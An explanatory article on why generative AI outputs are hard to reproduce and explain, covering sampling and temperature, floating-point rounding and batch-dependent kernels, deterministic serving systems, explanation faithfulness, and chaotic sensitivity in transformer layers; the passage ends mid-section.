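# Why generative AI models are hard to reproduce and explain

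## What does it mean to reproduce or explain a model's output?

Generative AI models are computer programs that produce new text, images, sound or video on request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. Unlike most software, these models often return different results for the same request. A chatbot asked the same question twice will usually give answers that differ in wording, and sometimes in substance. The companies that build these models can inspect every number inside them but still cannot fully explain why a model gave one answer and not another.

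Reproducing a model's output and explaining it are problems with different causes, and an engineer can solve one without making progress on the other. People tend to group them together under words like "unpredictable" or "black box". Understanding why they differ requires some knowledge of how a model produces an output.

### From scores to text

Most chatbots run on a large language model. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. More precisely, the model assigns probabilities to tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a neural network, a long calculation whose results depend on numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them.

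One run of the calculation, called a forward pass, takes in all the text so far and gives every token in the vocabulary a score, its logit. Logits can be any real number, so a formula called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. Jurafsky and Martin use a toy vocabulary of four tokens that might follow "So long and thanks for". The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises the probability of "all" to 0.95. Raising it to 10 makes the four probabilities almost equal, between 0.23 and 0.27.

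The software then picks a token, usually by sampling, which is a weighted random choice. At temperature 1, it picks "all" 44% of the time and "the" 33% of the time. The alternative is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Engineers also call this temperature zero, because sampling approaches greedy decoding as the temperature approaches zero. With either method, the software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the whole calculation again on the longer text, so each token becomes part of the input for every later choice. This repeats until a special token marks the end.

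Greedy decoding involves no randomness, so in theory the same prompt always yields the same text, though rounding errors on real servers can change it. Jurafsky and Martin note that developers seldom use it with large models because the text is generic and repetitive. Some leading commercial models no longer give users the choice. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's developer guide, says to remove the temperature setting whenever the model's reasoning mode is on, and that mode cannot be turned off in GPT-6 Astra. *Claude Fable 5*, AWS's reference page for Anthropic's model, says the temperature must be 1.0 or left unset.

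The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Every factor is at most one, so the product shrinks as the text grows. Suppose that at each step a second run has a 0.9 chance of producing the same token as the first run, provided the two texts have matched up to that point. The chance that the runs still match after ten tokens is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. For a hundred-token paragraph it is 0.9¹⁰⁰, so the same paragraph recurs about once in 38,000 runs. If the chance at each step is 0.99 instead, the paragraph recurs about 37 percent of the time, but a thousand-token answer still recurs only about once in 23,000 runs.

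A constant 0.9 is a simplification. In real text, many tokens are nearly determined by the text before them, while a few have a wide range of plausible alternatives. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) summarizes this with an average "branching factor", the effective number of plausible next tokens per step, and measures it on Meta's Llama-2 and Llama-3 models. A branching factor of 1 would allow only one answer. Even a factor of 1.2, chosen here for illustration, would give a hundred-token answer about 83 million effective variants (1.2¹⁰⁰). According to *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), the training that turns a raw model into a helpful, well-behaved chatbot concentrates probability on fewer continuations, especially early in an answer, and makes outputs more stable.

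### Images, and what a seed fixes

Many image generators work by diffusion. Schneider (2024) describes a prominent version in *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)*. In training, a program repeatedly adds a little random noise to real pictures until they look like pure static, and a neural network learns to reverse this. To make a new picture, the program starts from fresh static and uses the network to remove some of the noise at each step, guided by an encoded version of the user's text. The same request gives a different picture if the starting static is different.

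The static and the die rolls both come from a random-number generator, a formula that produces a long sequence of numbers from a single starting number, called the seed. Two runs with the same seed start from the same static or make the same rolls. But the seed doesn't fix the probabilities that the rolls act on. If these shift slightly because the vendor has updated the model or the server has done its arithmetic in a different order, the same roll can land on a different token. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) therefore advises researchers to treat a fixed seed and a temperature of zero as useful but not as guarantees, and to archive the raw outputs as well.

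For an exact replay, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) calls for a record of the model's exact revision, the exact bytes of the prompt, the software and driver versions, the hardware and its layout, the state of any saved calculations, and the other users' requests that the server processed in the same batch, among many other things. In Verma's view, even a complete record does not ensure an identical result, but it lets an engineer find out what changed.

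### Three standards of reproduction

Whether an output "reproduces" depends on how much has to match.

- Bitwise reproducibility means getting exactly the same output again, down to the last bit. Engineers need it to track down a bug, and auditors need it to reconstruct what a system did on a particular day.
- Distributional reproducibility means getting the same frequencies of outcomes over many runs, though single outputs differ. This is normally the standard for research claims about a model that samples.
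- The loosest standard asks only for the same conclusion: the wording may change so long as the diagnosis, the number or the decision stays put.

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, and Verma both make roughly this division. But Joshi and colleagues ask whether an output's meaning stays the same, while Verma asks whether the score on a set of tasks stays within a tolerance. A system can meet Verma's criterion even if some individual answers change.

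Verma measured the effect of prefix caching, in which a server reuses earlier calculations when several prompts begin the same way. Switching it on changed the text of 34 to 47 percent of answers to a set of school mathematics problems, even though greedy decoding was used throughout. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the 1 to 2 percent of answers that went from right to wrong were balanced by others that went from wrong to right. The system therefore met the task-level standard but not the bitwise one.

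The three standards do not form a strict order from weakest to strongest. Suppose a medical chatbot recommends surgery in 60 percent of runs and advises against it in the other 40 percent, both this month and next. Its distribution of outputs is perfectly reproducible, but a patient could not rely on its conclusion, because it can change from one run to the next.

Joshi and colleagues go further and argue that bitwise determinism is the wrong default goal. A language model defines a distribution of possible answers, and a test that checks one fixed answer per prompt misses the others, including rare and dangerous ones that appear only with repeated sampling. This is a good argument against judging a model by greedy decoding alone. It is a weaker argument against bitwise reproducibility, because an engineer can draw a thousand varied answers with a thousand recorded seeds and replay any one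 of them exactly. *BlockLock* (2026), a design for running models so that a request's logits are bitwise identical whatever else the server is doing, supports such seeded sampling by keeping a separate random-number state for each request.

### Explaining what, and how faithfully

Explanations also differ in scope. They can cover one output, a recurring behaviour or the whole model, and a good explanation of one can leave the other two unexplained. Suppose a chatbot tells a patient to double a dose. Someone might ask why it produced that sentence on that occasion. A safety team might ask why it tends to suggest higher doses to patients who sound worried. A scientist might ask how the network gets from a description of symptoms to medical advice.

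Sampling complicates the question of why a model produced a particular output. If "the" is sampled with a probability of 0.33, the model accounts for that probability, and chance accounts for whether "the" is picked. *Explainable Generative AI* (2026), a review of 63 papers from the University of Jyväskylä in Finland, concludes that explanations of generative models should cover the mechanisms that shape whole families of plausible outputs, not the cause of a single one. This seems too strong. The patient with the doubled dose can reasonably ask why the model gave that answer. "The model gave this advice a probability of 0.9 because of a phrase in your message" and "this was a one-in-a-thousand draw" would both answer the question, in different ways.

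An explanation can sound right and still be wrong. One that gets the model right is usually called "faithful". *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction, and a plausible explanation as one that people find convincing. The paper illustrates the difference with an imagined system that highlights the words supposedly responsible for each answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is correct and random punctuation when the answer is incorrect. People who use the system make better decisions because the odd highlights alert them to bad answers, even though every explanation it gives is false.

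*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses this definition, but notes that nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly. Researchers therefore measure faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. One proxy, from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. The observer sees a question and the model's answer, with and without the explanation, and then predicts the model's answer to a slightly altered question.

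This makes faithfulness measurable, but an explanation that predicts a model's outputs perfectly can still be wrong about how the model works. For example, two programs can sort a list by different methods and always return the same result, so a description of one would correctly predict the other's output. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model mostly needs correct predictions, but finding a hidden flaw that has not yet shown itself requires an accurate account of the model's workings. In what follows, a faithful explanation is one that matches how the model actually behaves or computes. When an explanation matches only one of these, it matters which one the study tested.

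Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree rather than all or nothing. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information and will not match the model on some inputs. They expect that strictly faithful explanations will probably never be found, and would rather ask how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and particular inputs.

### Why the two failures are separate

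Reproduction and explanation can each fail without the other. *BlockLock* gives bitwise identical logits on a fixed set of machines and software. An engineer can use it to run the same prompt a thousand times and get the same thousand-token answer each time, without learning anything about why the model gave that answer. With a fair die, by contrast, nobody can predict the next throw, but the die's symmetry explains why each face comes up one time in six, and the physics of tumbling objects explains why the throws look random.

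Repeatability makes a model's output easier to explain. A researcher who wants to know whether a certain phrase caused an answer can delete the phrase and run the model again. If the answer varies between runs of the same prompt, a single comparison can't show whether the deletion caused a change, so the researcher has to compare how often the answer appears over many runs with and without the phrase.

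### Schneider's eight reasons

Researchers were trying to explain AI systems before chatbots, but they focused mainly on classifiers, programs that sort an input into one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or not spam. Johannes Schneider of the University of Liechtenstein made an early systematic attempt to describe what changes when a program generates content instead. His 2024 survey gives eight reasons why explanation gets harder.

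| Reason | What makes generative models harder |
|---|---|
| Lack of access | Companies keep the internals and training data of the most popular models private, which rules out many methods |
| Interactivity | An output may result from several rounds of exchange with a person |
| Complex systems, models, data and training | Models are very large, go through several stages of training, and may work with tools such as search engines |
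| Complex outputs | A text or image embodies many decisions, a classifier's label only one |
| Explanations are hard to evaluate | Open-ended tasks often lack benchmarks against which to check an explanation |
| Diverse users | The same model serves schoolchildren and specialists, who need different explanations |
| Risk of ethical violations | A model's explanation of itself can be offensive or biased even when the output is not |
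| Technical shortcomings | A model that invents facts can also invent reasons |

Some of the eight reasons on the list depend on circumstances. Lack of access is no obstacle with the many models whose parameters anyone can download, and the diversity of users is a problem of how to present explanations. Three of the reasons would remain even for a researcher with full access, plenty of time and a single expert reader.

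Interaction, scale and the amount of information in the output all make generative models harder to explain. Schneider argues that when an answer comes at the end of a long exchange, an explanation has to cover how the person and the model influenced each other, as in a negotiation between them. Models have also grown since Schneider wrote about ones with hundreds of billions of parameters. By August 2026, Jurafsky and Martin put the top of the range at many trillions. Schneider estimates that a generative model's output holds thousands to millions of bits of information, compared with one bit for a yes-or-no classifier. A reader can ask separately about a text's tone, style, facts and order. Schneider thinks it is nearly impossible for a user to understand the reasons behind every detail, so any usable explanation has to choose which details to cover.

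Schneider supports these reasons with arguments rather than measurements and doesn't estimate how much each contributes. The list also omits randomness. The Jyväskylä review, which builds on Schneider's survey, adds that identical inputs may lead to different outputs, which complicates the question of why a specific output occurred.

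## Why does the same prompt give different answers when randomness is switched off?

Greedy decoding should give the same text for the same prompt every time, but on real servers it often doesn't. Horace He described a test of this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025. The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, and generated 1,000 tokens each time by greedy decoding. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

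The model, prompt and settings were the same throughout. The differences came from rounding and from how a server shares its work among users.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most of the numbers in a neural network in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits plus an exponent for the number's size. Take a computer that keeps three digits. It can store 1000 (1.00 × 10³) and 1010 (1.01 × 10³) but nothing in between. If it adds 4 to 1000, the exact answer of 1004 rounds back to 1000, and adding another 4 changes nothing either. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1008 rounds up to 1010:

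(1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000

1000 + (4 + 4) = 1010

In ordinary arithmetic the grouping makes no difference, a property called associativity. Floating-point addition is not associative.

Many language models run in BF16, a 16-bit format so coarse that the next number it can store after 1 is roughly 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two orders. In BF16, adding the two small numbers first gives 1.0078, while adding each of them to the 1 in turn gives exactly 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer steps, both orders give the same result for these numbers, though not for all numbers.

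Longer sums have more possible outcomes. Thinking Machines took eight numbers that add up to exactly zero, summed them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals, all very close to zero. A forward pass contains a vast number of sums, most of them far longer than eight terms, and changing the order of any of them can shift the logits slightly.

### Parallel threads or other users?

Rounding explains why the order of addition matters, but not why that order changes between runs. A common explanation is that the hardware works in parallel. Language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which split a sum among many threads that work at the same time. If each thread adds its share to the total as soon as it finishes, the order depends on which threads finish first. Yuan and colleagues give this explanation, attributing the order to thread scheduling.

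Thinking Machines argues that this explanation is mostly wrong for language models. A kernel, the small program that carries out one operation on a GPU, can let threads add to a total in the order they finish. But a typical forward pass contains no such kernels, because programmers have found equally fast ways to combine the threads' results in a fixed order. The company multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits every time. *LLM-42*, a 2026 study by Gond, Kamath and colleagues from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, agrees that the forward pass avoids these kernels. The explanation does apply to part of training, where one common operation is much slower without such kernels.

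A server groups requests into batches because a GPU handles many at once more efficiently than one at a time. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so it can change from run to run. Many kernels add numbers differently depending on the batch size. With a large batch, each GPU core can take one request and add up its numbers from start to finish. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each request's sum among several cores and adds the partial sums at the end. Grouping the same numbers differently changes the rounding.

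No text passes from one user's request to another's in this process. If the server received the same requests at the same times, it would produce identical outputs. But users can't see or control how many other people are using the service, so the variation looks random to them. Thinking Machines expects the same effect on other kinds of processor.

The best evidence for this account is that all 1,000 Feynman texts came out identical when the company replaced the kernels with ones that add in the same order for any batch size. The GPU was still running its threads in parallel, so their timing cannot explain the original 80 texts. The experiments by Yuan and colleagues don't contradict this, because they compare set-ups with different batch sizes, numbers of GPUs or types of GPU, each of which can change the order of addition without any randomness. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, the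 documentation of a widely used open-source program for serving models, also names varying batch sizes as the main source of the differences.

Server activity can affect how a text is divided for processing, as well as the batch size. *DETENT* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a server may process a text of 150 tokens all at once, or process 100 together and the other 50 one by one. The sums are grouped differently in each case. This probably explains why Verma found that reusing earlier calculations changed so many answers under greedy decoding.

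### How a small shift changes a token

Most small shifts in the logits have no visible effect. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured these shifts by running test questions 50 times in batches with other, randomly chosen questions. The tests used four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on four kinds of chip. About 90 percent of the probabilities recorded for the ten most likely tokens varied by less than 0.01 percentage points across the runs, and only about 1 percent varied by as much as 5 points.

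The logits themselves shifted by similar amounts everywhere. What differed was the effect on the probabilities, which was large mainly for tokens with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The softmax formula explains this. With only two candidate tokens and a temperature of 1, the probability of the first depends on the gap d between their logits:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

A small change in the gap d changes the probability p by about p(1 − p) times as much. When p is 0.5, a change of 0.1 in d moves p by about 2.5 percentage points. When p is 0.99, the same change moves p by only about 0.1 points, so small changes in the gap barely affect tokens whose probability is close to 1.

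Greedy decoding changes its choice only if the shift reverses the order of the top two tokens, which normally requires a near tie. Yuan and colleagues give an example from a model's reasoning. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" had 43.91 percent. In another, "have" had 46.65 percent and "know" had 46.64 percent, so the model chose "have" instead, and each later token then depended on that word.

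A long answer contains many steps, so even rare near ties are likely to turn up somewhere in it. Fu and colleagues found shifts of similar size across all four models and chips, and across versions of Google's Gemma 3 from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. They conclude that when one model's output is less stable than another's, it is probably because the less stable model has more uncertain tokens or writes longer answers, rather than because its arithmetic is noisier.

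The effect of batch size itself is less clear. Fu and colleagues saw larger variations in larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues saw larger variations in smaller ones. But Fu's team measured what happened when the other questions in the batch changed, and Yuan's measured what happened when the number of GPUs changed. Operators can't determine a safe batch size from either result.

### What this does to test scores

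Yuan and colleagues examined whether rounding could change a model's score on a standard test. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters under 12 configurations: two types of GPU, either two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. They repeated this in three number formats, always with greedy decoding. One test was AIME'24, a set of problems from a mathematics competition for American high school students.

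The largest effect was in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model that writes a long chain of thought before answering. Its accuracy on AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 configurations in BF16. The standard deviation was 5.74 points in FP16, a 16-bit format with somewhat finer steps, and zero in FP32.

However, AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.33 points, and a standard deviation of 9.15 points amounts to fewer than three problems. On MATH500, a much larger set, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was only 1.04 points. The two models that don't write long chains of thought varied by less than 2 points even on AIME'24. The 9-point figure is therefore not typical of how far scores move, though it is a good reason to distrust a single run on a small test.

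Individual answers were much less stable than scores. In BF16, the reasoning model's text differed between configurations on more than 90 percent of the MATH500 problems, compared with 2.2 percent in FP32. Xin and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed only the server load. They gave Qwen3-30B 1,319 school mathematics problems at three load levels. The text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, while overall accuracy stayed between 93.7 and 94.0 percent.

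A simple way to make test scores more stable is to sample many answers and average their scores. When Yuan and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each AIME'24 problem, the reasoning model's average accuracy varied by 0.37 points in BF16 and 0.74 points in FP32. BF16, the coarser format, varied less, presumably by chance, so any advantage of FP32 was too small to see. They recommend averaging over several runs when resources allow, and using FP32 when relying on a single greedy run.

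FP32 makes the shifts so small that they rarely reverse a near tie, although the order of addition can still vary. FP32 also doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues offer a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the parameters in 16 bits but does the calculations in 32. It needs 34 percent less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4 percent of answers diverged with it.

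### Fixing the order of addition

Anyone who needs bit-for-bit identical output every time has to make the calculation batch-invariant, so that the numbers in a request are added in the same order regardless of the server's other work. Operations that treat each number separately are already batch-invariant. Thinking Machines had to change the three operations that add numbers together.

- RMSNorm rescales a list of numbers by their typical size, which requires adding up their squares. The simplest fix is to give each list to a single core every time, even if other cores sit idle.
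- Matrix multiplication, which does most of the work in a forward pass, is a long series of multiplications and additions. The company used one fixed method for all batch sizes, at a cost of about 20 percent of the operation's speed.
- Attention, the operation that lets a token draw on earlier tokens, was the hardest. Its sums run over all the earlier text, and a server has to split them among cores to be fast.

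The solution for attention was to fix the size of each piece rather than the number of pieces. A text of 1,000 tokens, for example, is always split into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however many cores are free. Otherwise, it might be split into four pieces of 250 one time and two of 500 another.

### The price of repeatability

With the first version of the new kernels, a batch of 1,000 short answers took 55 seconds, compared with 26 seconds on an ordinary server. Some improvement to attention reduced this to 42 seconds, still about 62 percent longer than on the ordinary server. Later the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34 percent for a version built into SGLang.

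On a server with mixed traffic, one request that needs a repeatable answer can slow down the others in its batch, an effect that averages hide. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together on SGLang, which produced 931 tokens per second in normal operation. When one request needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, even though the other ten requests did not need them, and output fell to 415 tokens per second.

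LLM-42, their alternative, lets the server generate tokens in the usual fast way and checks them afterwards. Every few dozen tokens, it recalculates them in a pass of fixed size, so the additions always happen in the same order. At the first mismatch, it substitutes the recalculated token and discards everything after it. It also replaces the saved intermediate results with those from the check, since small errors in them could affect later tokens. Only requests marked as needing repeatable answers are checked. In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, within 3 percent of normal speed. More than half of requests never needed a correction.

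Another approach is to keep the shape of the batch constant. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches so that the existing fast kernels always receive the same shape. *BlockLock* also fixes the shape. In a test with batches of four and answers of 64 tokens, its response time was only 0.5 to 0.8 percent longer than that of a basic method that also pads its batches, so the test is weak evidence of how much *BlockLock* would slow a busy commercial server.

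Deterministic modes don't always make a model's calculations repeatable. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026), a study from Duke University, tested the modes built into SGLang and vLLM, another open-source serving program. Most versions of these modes passed every test with one Llama model, but all four produced mismatched logits in every category of test with Google's Gemma3-4B. One of vLLM's versions matched in only 193 of 296 comparisons between different batches. Some mismatches arose because a kernel's method depended on the length of the longest text in the batch.

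Qin and colleagues therefore started by defining determinism formally. A system is deterministic if, in any two runs with the same configuration, prompt and starting state for the random-number generator, the logits and tokens match bit for bit at every position both runs reach. They then built a serving program, Vosti, and wrote a computer-checked proof that it meets this definition, assuming that the compiler and the GPU behave as specified. Vosti passed all 5,488 of their comparisons across seven models. It generates tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but it is slower than both SGLang's deterministic mode and ordinary serving.

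Detent, which Xin and colleagues published in November 2026, makes deterministic serving nearly as fast as ordinary serving. They noticed that many fast kernels are batch-invariant by themselves, but the serving program chooses which kernel to use based on the batch. The built-in deterministic modes avoid this by allowing only one conservative kernel for each operation. Detent keeps the fast kernels and fixes the few values that determine the choice, six for Llama-3.1-70B and nine for Qwen3-30B. Before the server starts, Detent takes 10 to 20 minutes to find the fastest settings for the expected traffic.

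With this tuning, Detent takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the same program in normal operation, while the built-in deterministic modes take 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. The largest gaps between Detent and the built-in modes came in overloaded runs, where requests arrived faster than the slower modes could process them. When each system ran at a load it could handle, the built-in modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent in the cases Xin and colleagues tested. Detent can slow down considerably when the traffic changes. With settings tuned for short conversations, the server took more than four times as long as it should have on one workload of long documents.

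Xin and colleagues also compared Detent with their own adaptation of LLM-42 on live traffic. Even when only 2 percent of requests needed repeatable answers, LLM-42 was 15 to 20 percent slower than Detent, which made every answer repeatable. LLM-42 had a small advantage when processing long documents in bulk, as long as no more than a fifth of them needed repeatable answers.

### What a repeatable server does not guarantee

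All these guarantees apply to one fixed set-up. Thinking Machines notes that a different GPU or software version can give a different result, though each will give its own result every time. Vosti runs on only one GPU, and its proof does not cover agreement between different number formats, compilers or types of hardware. Detent works across several GPUs, but changing their number or the tuned settings can change the text. A laboratory that wants to reproduce another's output exactly therefore needs the same equipment and configuration, as well as the same model and prompt. FP32 helps more when set-ups differ, because it makes the shifts smaller whatever their cause. The FP32 test, in which 2.2 percent of answers diverged, included two types of GPU.

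Repeatable does not mean correct, either. Qin and colleagues point out that a program which always returned zeros would satisfy their definition perfectly.

People who use a model through a company's service have even less control. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a study of planning with language models, notes that commercial services don't promise identical outputs even at temperature zero, for reasons that include batching, kernel changes and unannounced model updates. To limit the problem, the study ran the methods it compared on the same day, used a fixed model version where available, and repeated part of the work on a model with public parameters.

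Users can't turn sampling off in DeepSeek's reasoning model, just as they can't in GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment with a graduate economics exam, found that the DeepSeek model accepts a temperature setting but ignores it. The same prompt, sent twice at temperature zero, produced the same correct answer with different working. An outsider can't tell how much of such a difference comes from sampling and how much from rounding.

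### Does determinism hide what a model can do?

Joshi and colleagues argue against making inference deterministic because it hides abilities that appear only when a model can try several lines of reasoning. In one experiment, models classified the sentiment of reviews and online comments, or detected sarcasm in them. The researchers compared each model's single greedy answer with a majority vote over 16 sampled answers. For most models, the greedy answers were 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate.

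For example, suppose a model gives the right label 60 percent of the time when it samples, but the wrong one under greedy decoding. A majority vote over nine samples is right about 73 percent of the time, while the greedy answer is always wrong.

This result concerns greedy decoding, not repeatability. Joshi and colleagues use "deterministic" to mean greedy decoding, and say that the designers of batch-invariant kernels advocate it. But those kernels only ensure that the same input produces the same logits, and they work with any decoding method. A server can still sample varied answers and reproduce them from their seeds.

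LMSYS's version of SGLang already accepts a separate seed for each request, so sampling at a temperature above zero is repeatable. Xin and colleagues sampled 512 answers at temperature 1 and replayed all of them bit for bit while changing the other requests in the batch. An experiment would have to use the same sampling method on a batch-invariant server and an ordinary one to show that repeatability itself hides an ability. Comparing greedy decoding with a vote among several answers wouldn't show this, because it changes both the decoding method and the number of attempts.

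The paper's numbers are also weak evidence for how much voting over several answers helps. The caption of its chart of accuracy against number of samples includes the word "Placeholder", and the caption of its table of safety results refers to "our simulations". The general case for voting rests on earlier research.

Joshi and colleagues make a stronger point when they warn that greedy decoding can hide rare harmful answers. If a model has a probability q of giving a harmful answer to a prompt, the chance of at least one harmful answer in k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. When q is 1 percent, that chance is about 15 percent over 16 attempts, yet a single greedy answer may look safe. Safety testers therefore need to sample many times, and recorded seeds let them replay a harmful answer while they look for its cause. Joshi and colleagues worry that an attacker could also repeat a successful attack.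 That is a risk if a service uses greedy decoding or lets users choose the seed, but a company can choose a new seed for each request and keep the record private.

Rounding errors can't replace sampling as a way to get varied answers. If one token has a probability of 60 percent and another 30 percent, a sampler picks the second in about three runs out of ten. Greedy decoding will almost never pick it, because rounding errors are too small to close the gap.

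Exact repeatability is also useful in reinforcement learning, where a model writes answers and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. One program usually writes the answers and another recalculates their probabilities for the update. If the two round differently, the update uses slightly wrong probabilities. In one of Xin and colleagues' experiments, the average reward in an ordinary set-up fell from 0.73 to 0.44 over about 200 training steps. With bitwise identical calculations, the reward reached 0.84. Thinking Machines saw a similar collapse, but found that a statistical correction for the mismatch also prevented it.

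Joshi and colleagues accept that determinism is useful for this kind of training, for finding bugs and for checking that an update hasn't broken anything, but they object to making it the default. Gond and colleagues also think most requests don't need it, and designed LLM-42 so that only the requests that do are slowed. That made sense when one such request could halve a server's output. If Detent's results hold for other models and traffic, an operator could make every answer repeatable with each token taking 4 to 17 percent longer, and still sample as freely as before.

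## How does a tiny difference grow into a different answer or a different model?

Rounding changes a model's logits only slightly, but the calculation itself can amplify that difference until two greedy runs of the same prompt produce completely different texts.

This property is called sensitivity, and it looks much like randomness to someone who sees only the answers. A program that samples can give different answers from exactly the same starting point because it draws new random numbers each time. A sensitive program always gives the same answer from the same starting point, but a tiny change in that starting point can lead to a very different answer. Recording the seed makes sampling repeatable but doesn't reduce sensitivity, so an engineer also has to make the starting points match exactly or stop the difference from growing.

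Training a model is also a sensitive process, and there a small difference can lead to a different model.

### Chaos in a simple rule

A simple rule doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. Starting from 0.2, it gives 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and then 0.2 again. Starting from 0.2001, it gives 0.4002, 0.8004, 0.6008 and 0.2016. The gap between the two sequences doubles at every step, so after 12 steps the first is back at 0.2 while the second has reached 0.6096.

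Many systems behave like this while the gap is small. If δ₀ is the gap at the start and δₜ is the gap after t steps, then

|δₜ| ≈ |δ₀| × exp(λt)

The number λ is the Lyapunov exponent, which here is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. A positive exponent means that nearby starting points separate exponentially, and a negative one means that they move closer together.

Doubling alone is a linear rule: its effects are proportional to its input, and the effects of two inputs simply add up. Repeated doubling would send the numbers off to infinity. Dropping the whole-number part is nonlinear, and it keeps them between 0 and 1. Deterministic chaos needs this combination of stretching and folding. The rule is fixed and its values stay within bounds, but they never settle into a repeating cycle, and neighbouring starting points separate exponentially. (The start at 0.2 happens to repeat, but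 almost all others never do.)

### How a perturbation travels through a model

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) looked for stretching and folding in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model represents each token as a list of 1,536 numbers, its hidden state, and passes it through 28 layers. They calculated how much each part of a layer magnifies a small change, or perturbation.

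- Attention can magnify a perturbation in every layer. It takes a weighted average of information from the earlier tokens, and a perturbation changes the weights as well as the information. This makes the effect nonlinear.
- The feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, also magnifies perturbations in their most sensitive direction in every layer. Averaged over all directions, it magnifies them everywhere except in the first few layers.
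- Normalisation rescales the hidden state to a standard size. If an earlier block has inflated the numbers, normalisation shrinks them again, along with any perturbation.
- The residual connection adds each block's input to its output, so a perturbation can bypass the block and continue to the next layer.

Overall, a perturbation grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle of the network, and shrank in the last layers. The researchers repeated this part of the work on Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, and saw the same pattern.

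They then tested whole texts, using only the 1.5-billion-parameter model. They made different tiny random changes to the numbers representing the prompt, generated an answer for each change by greedy decoding, and compared the answers in pairs. In about 90 percent of pairs, the two texts were identical at first, then diverged abruptly at a single token.

The choice of token explains this pattern. As long as both runs choose the same tokens, their texts stay identical and the perturbation remains only in the model's hidden states. It may even shrink there, which gives a negative Lyapunov exponent for that stretch. Once the runs choose different tokens, their inputs contain different words, which is a far larger difference than the original perturbation. The texts then separate quickly.

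An exponential curve therefore fits the data poorly. Jaca and colleagues accept that discrete tokens prevent a robust overall estimate of the Lyapunov exponent, so they instead count the tokens the model writes before the two texts first differ.

They also limited how far back each token could attend. When each token could attend only to itself, the perturbation couldn't spread and the texts never separated. With a very short window, the texts separated almost at once. With an intermediate window, they stayed identical for the whole test, because the model generated enough identical tokens to fill the window before the perturbation could change one. The perturbed prompt was then outside the window. With a long window, the prompt stayed inside it and the texts eventually separated.

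Attention is the only part of the network that carries information between tokens, so a perturbation can only spread between tokens through attention. A longer memory can make a model more stable, because more shared text dilutes the perturbation, or less stable, because the perturbation stays in the window and can keep affecting the output for longer.

### Plateaus, jumps and near ties

In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) used much smaller perturbations and looked at a single forward pass. They found three regimes in Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, depending on the size of the change to the input.

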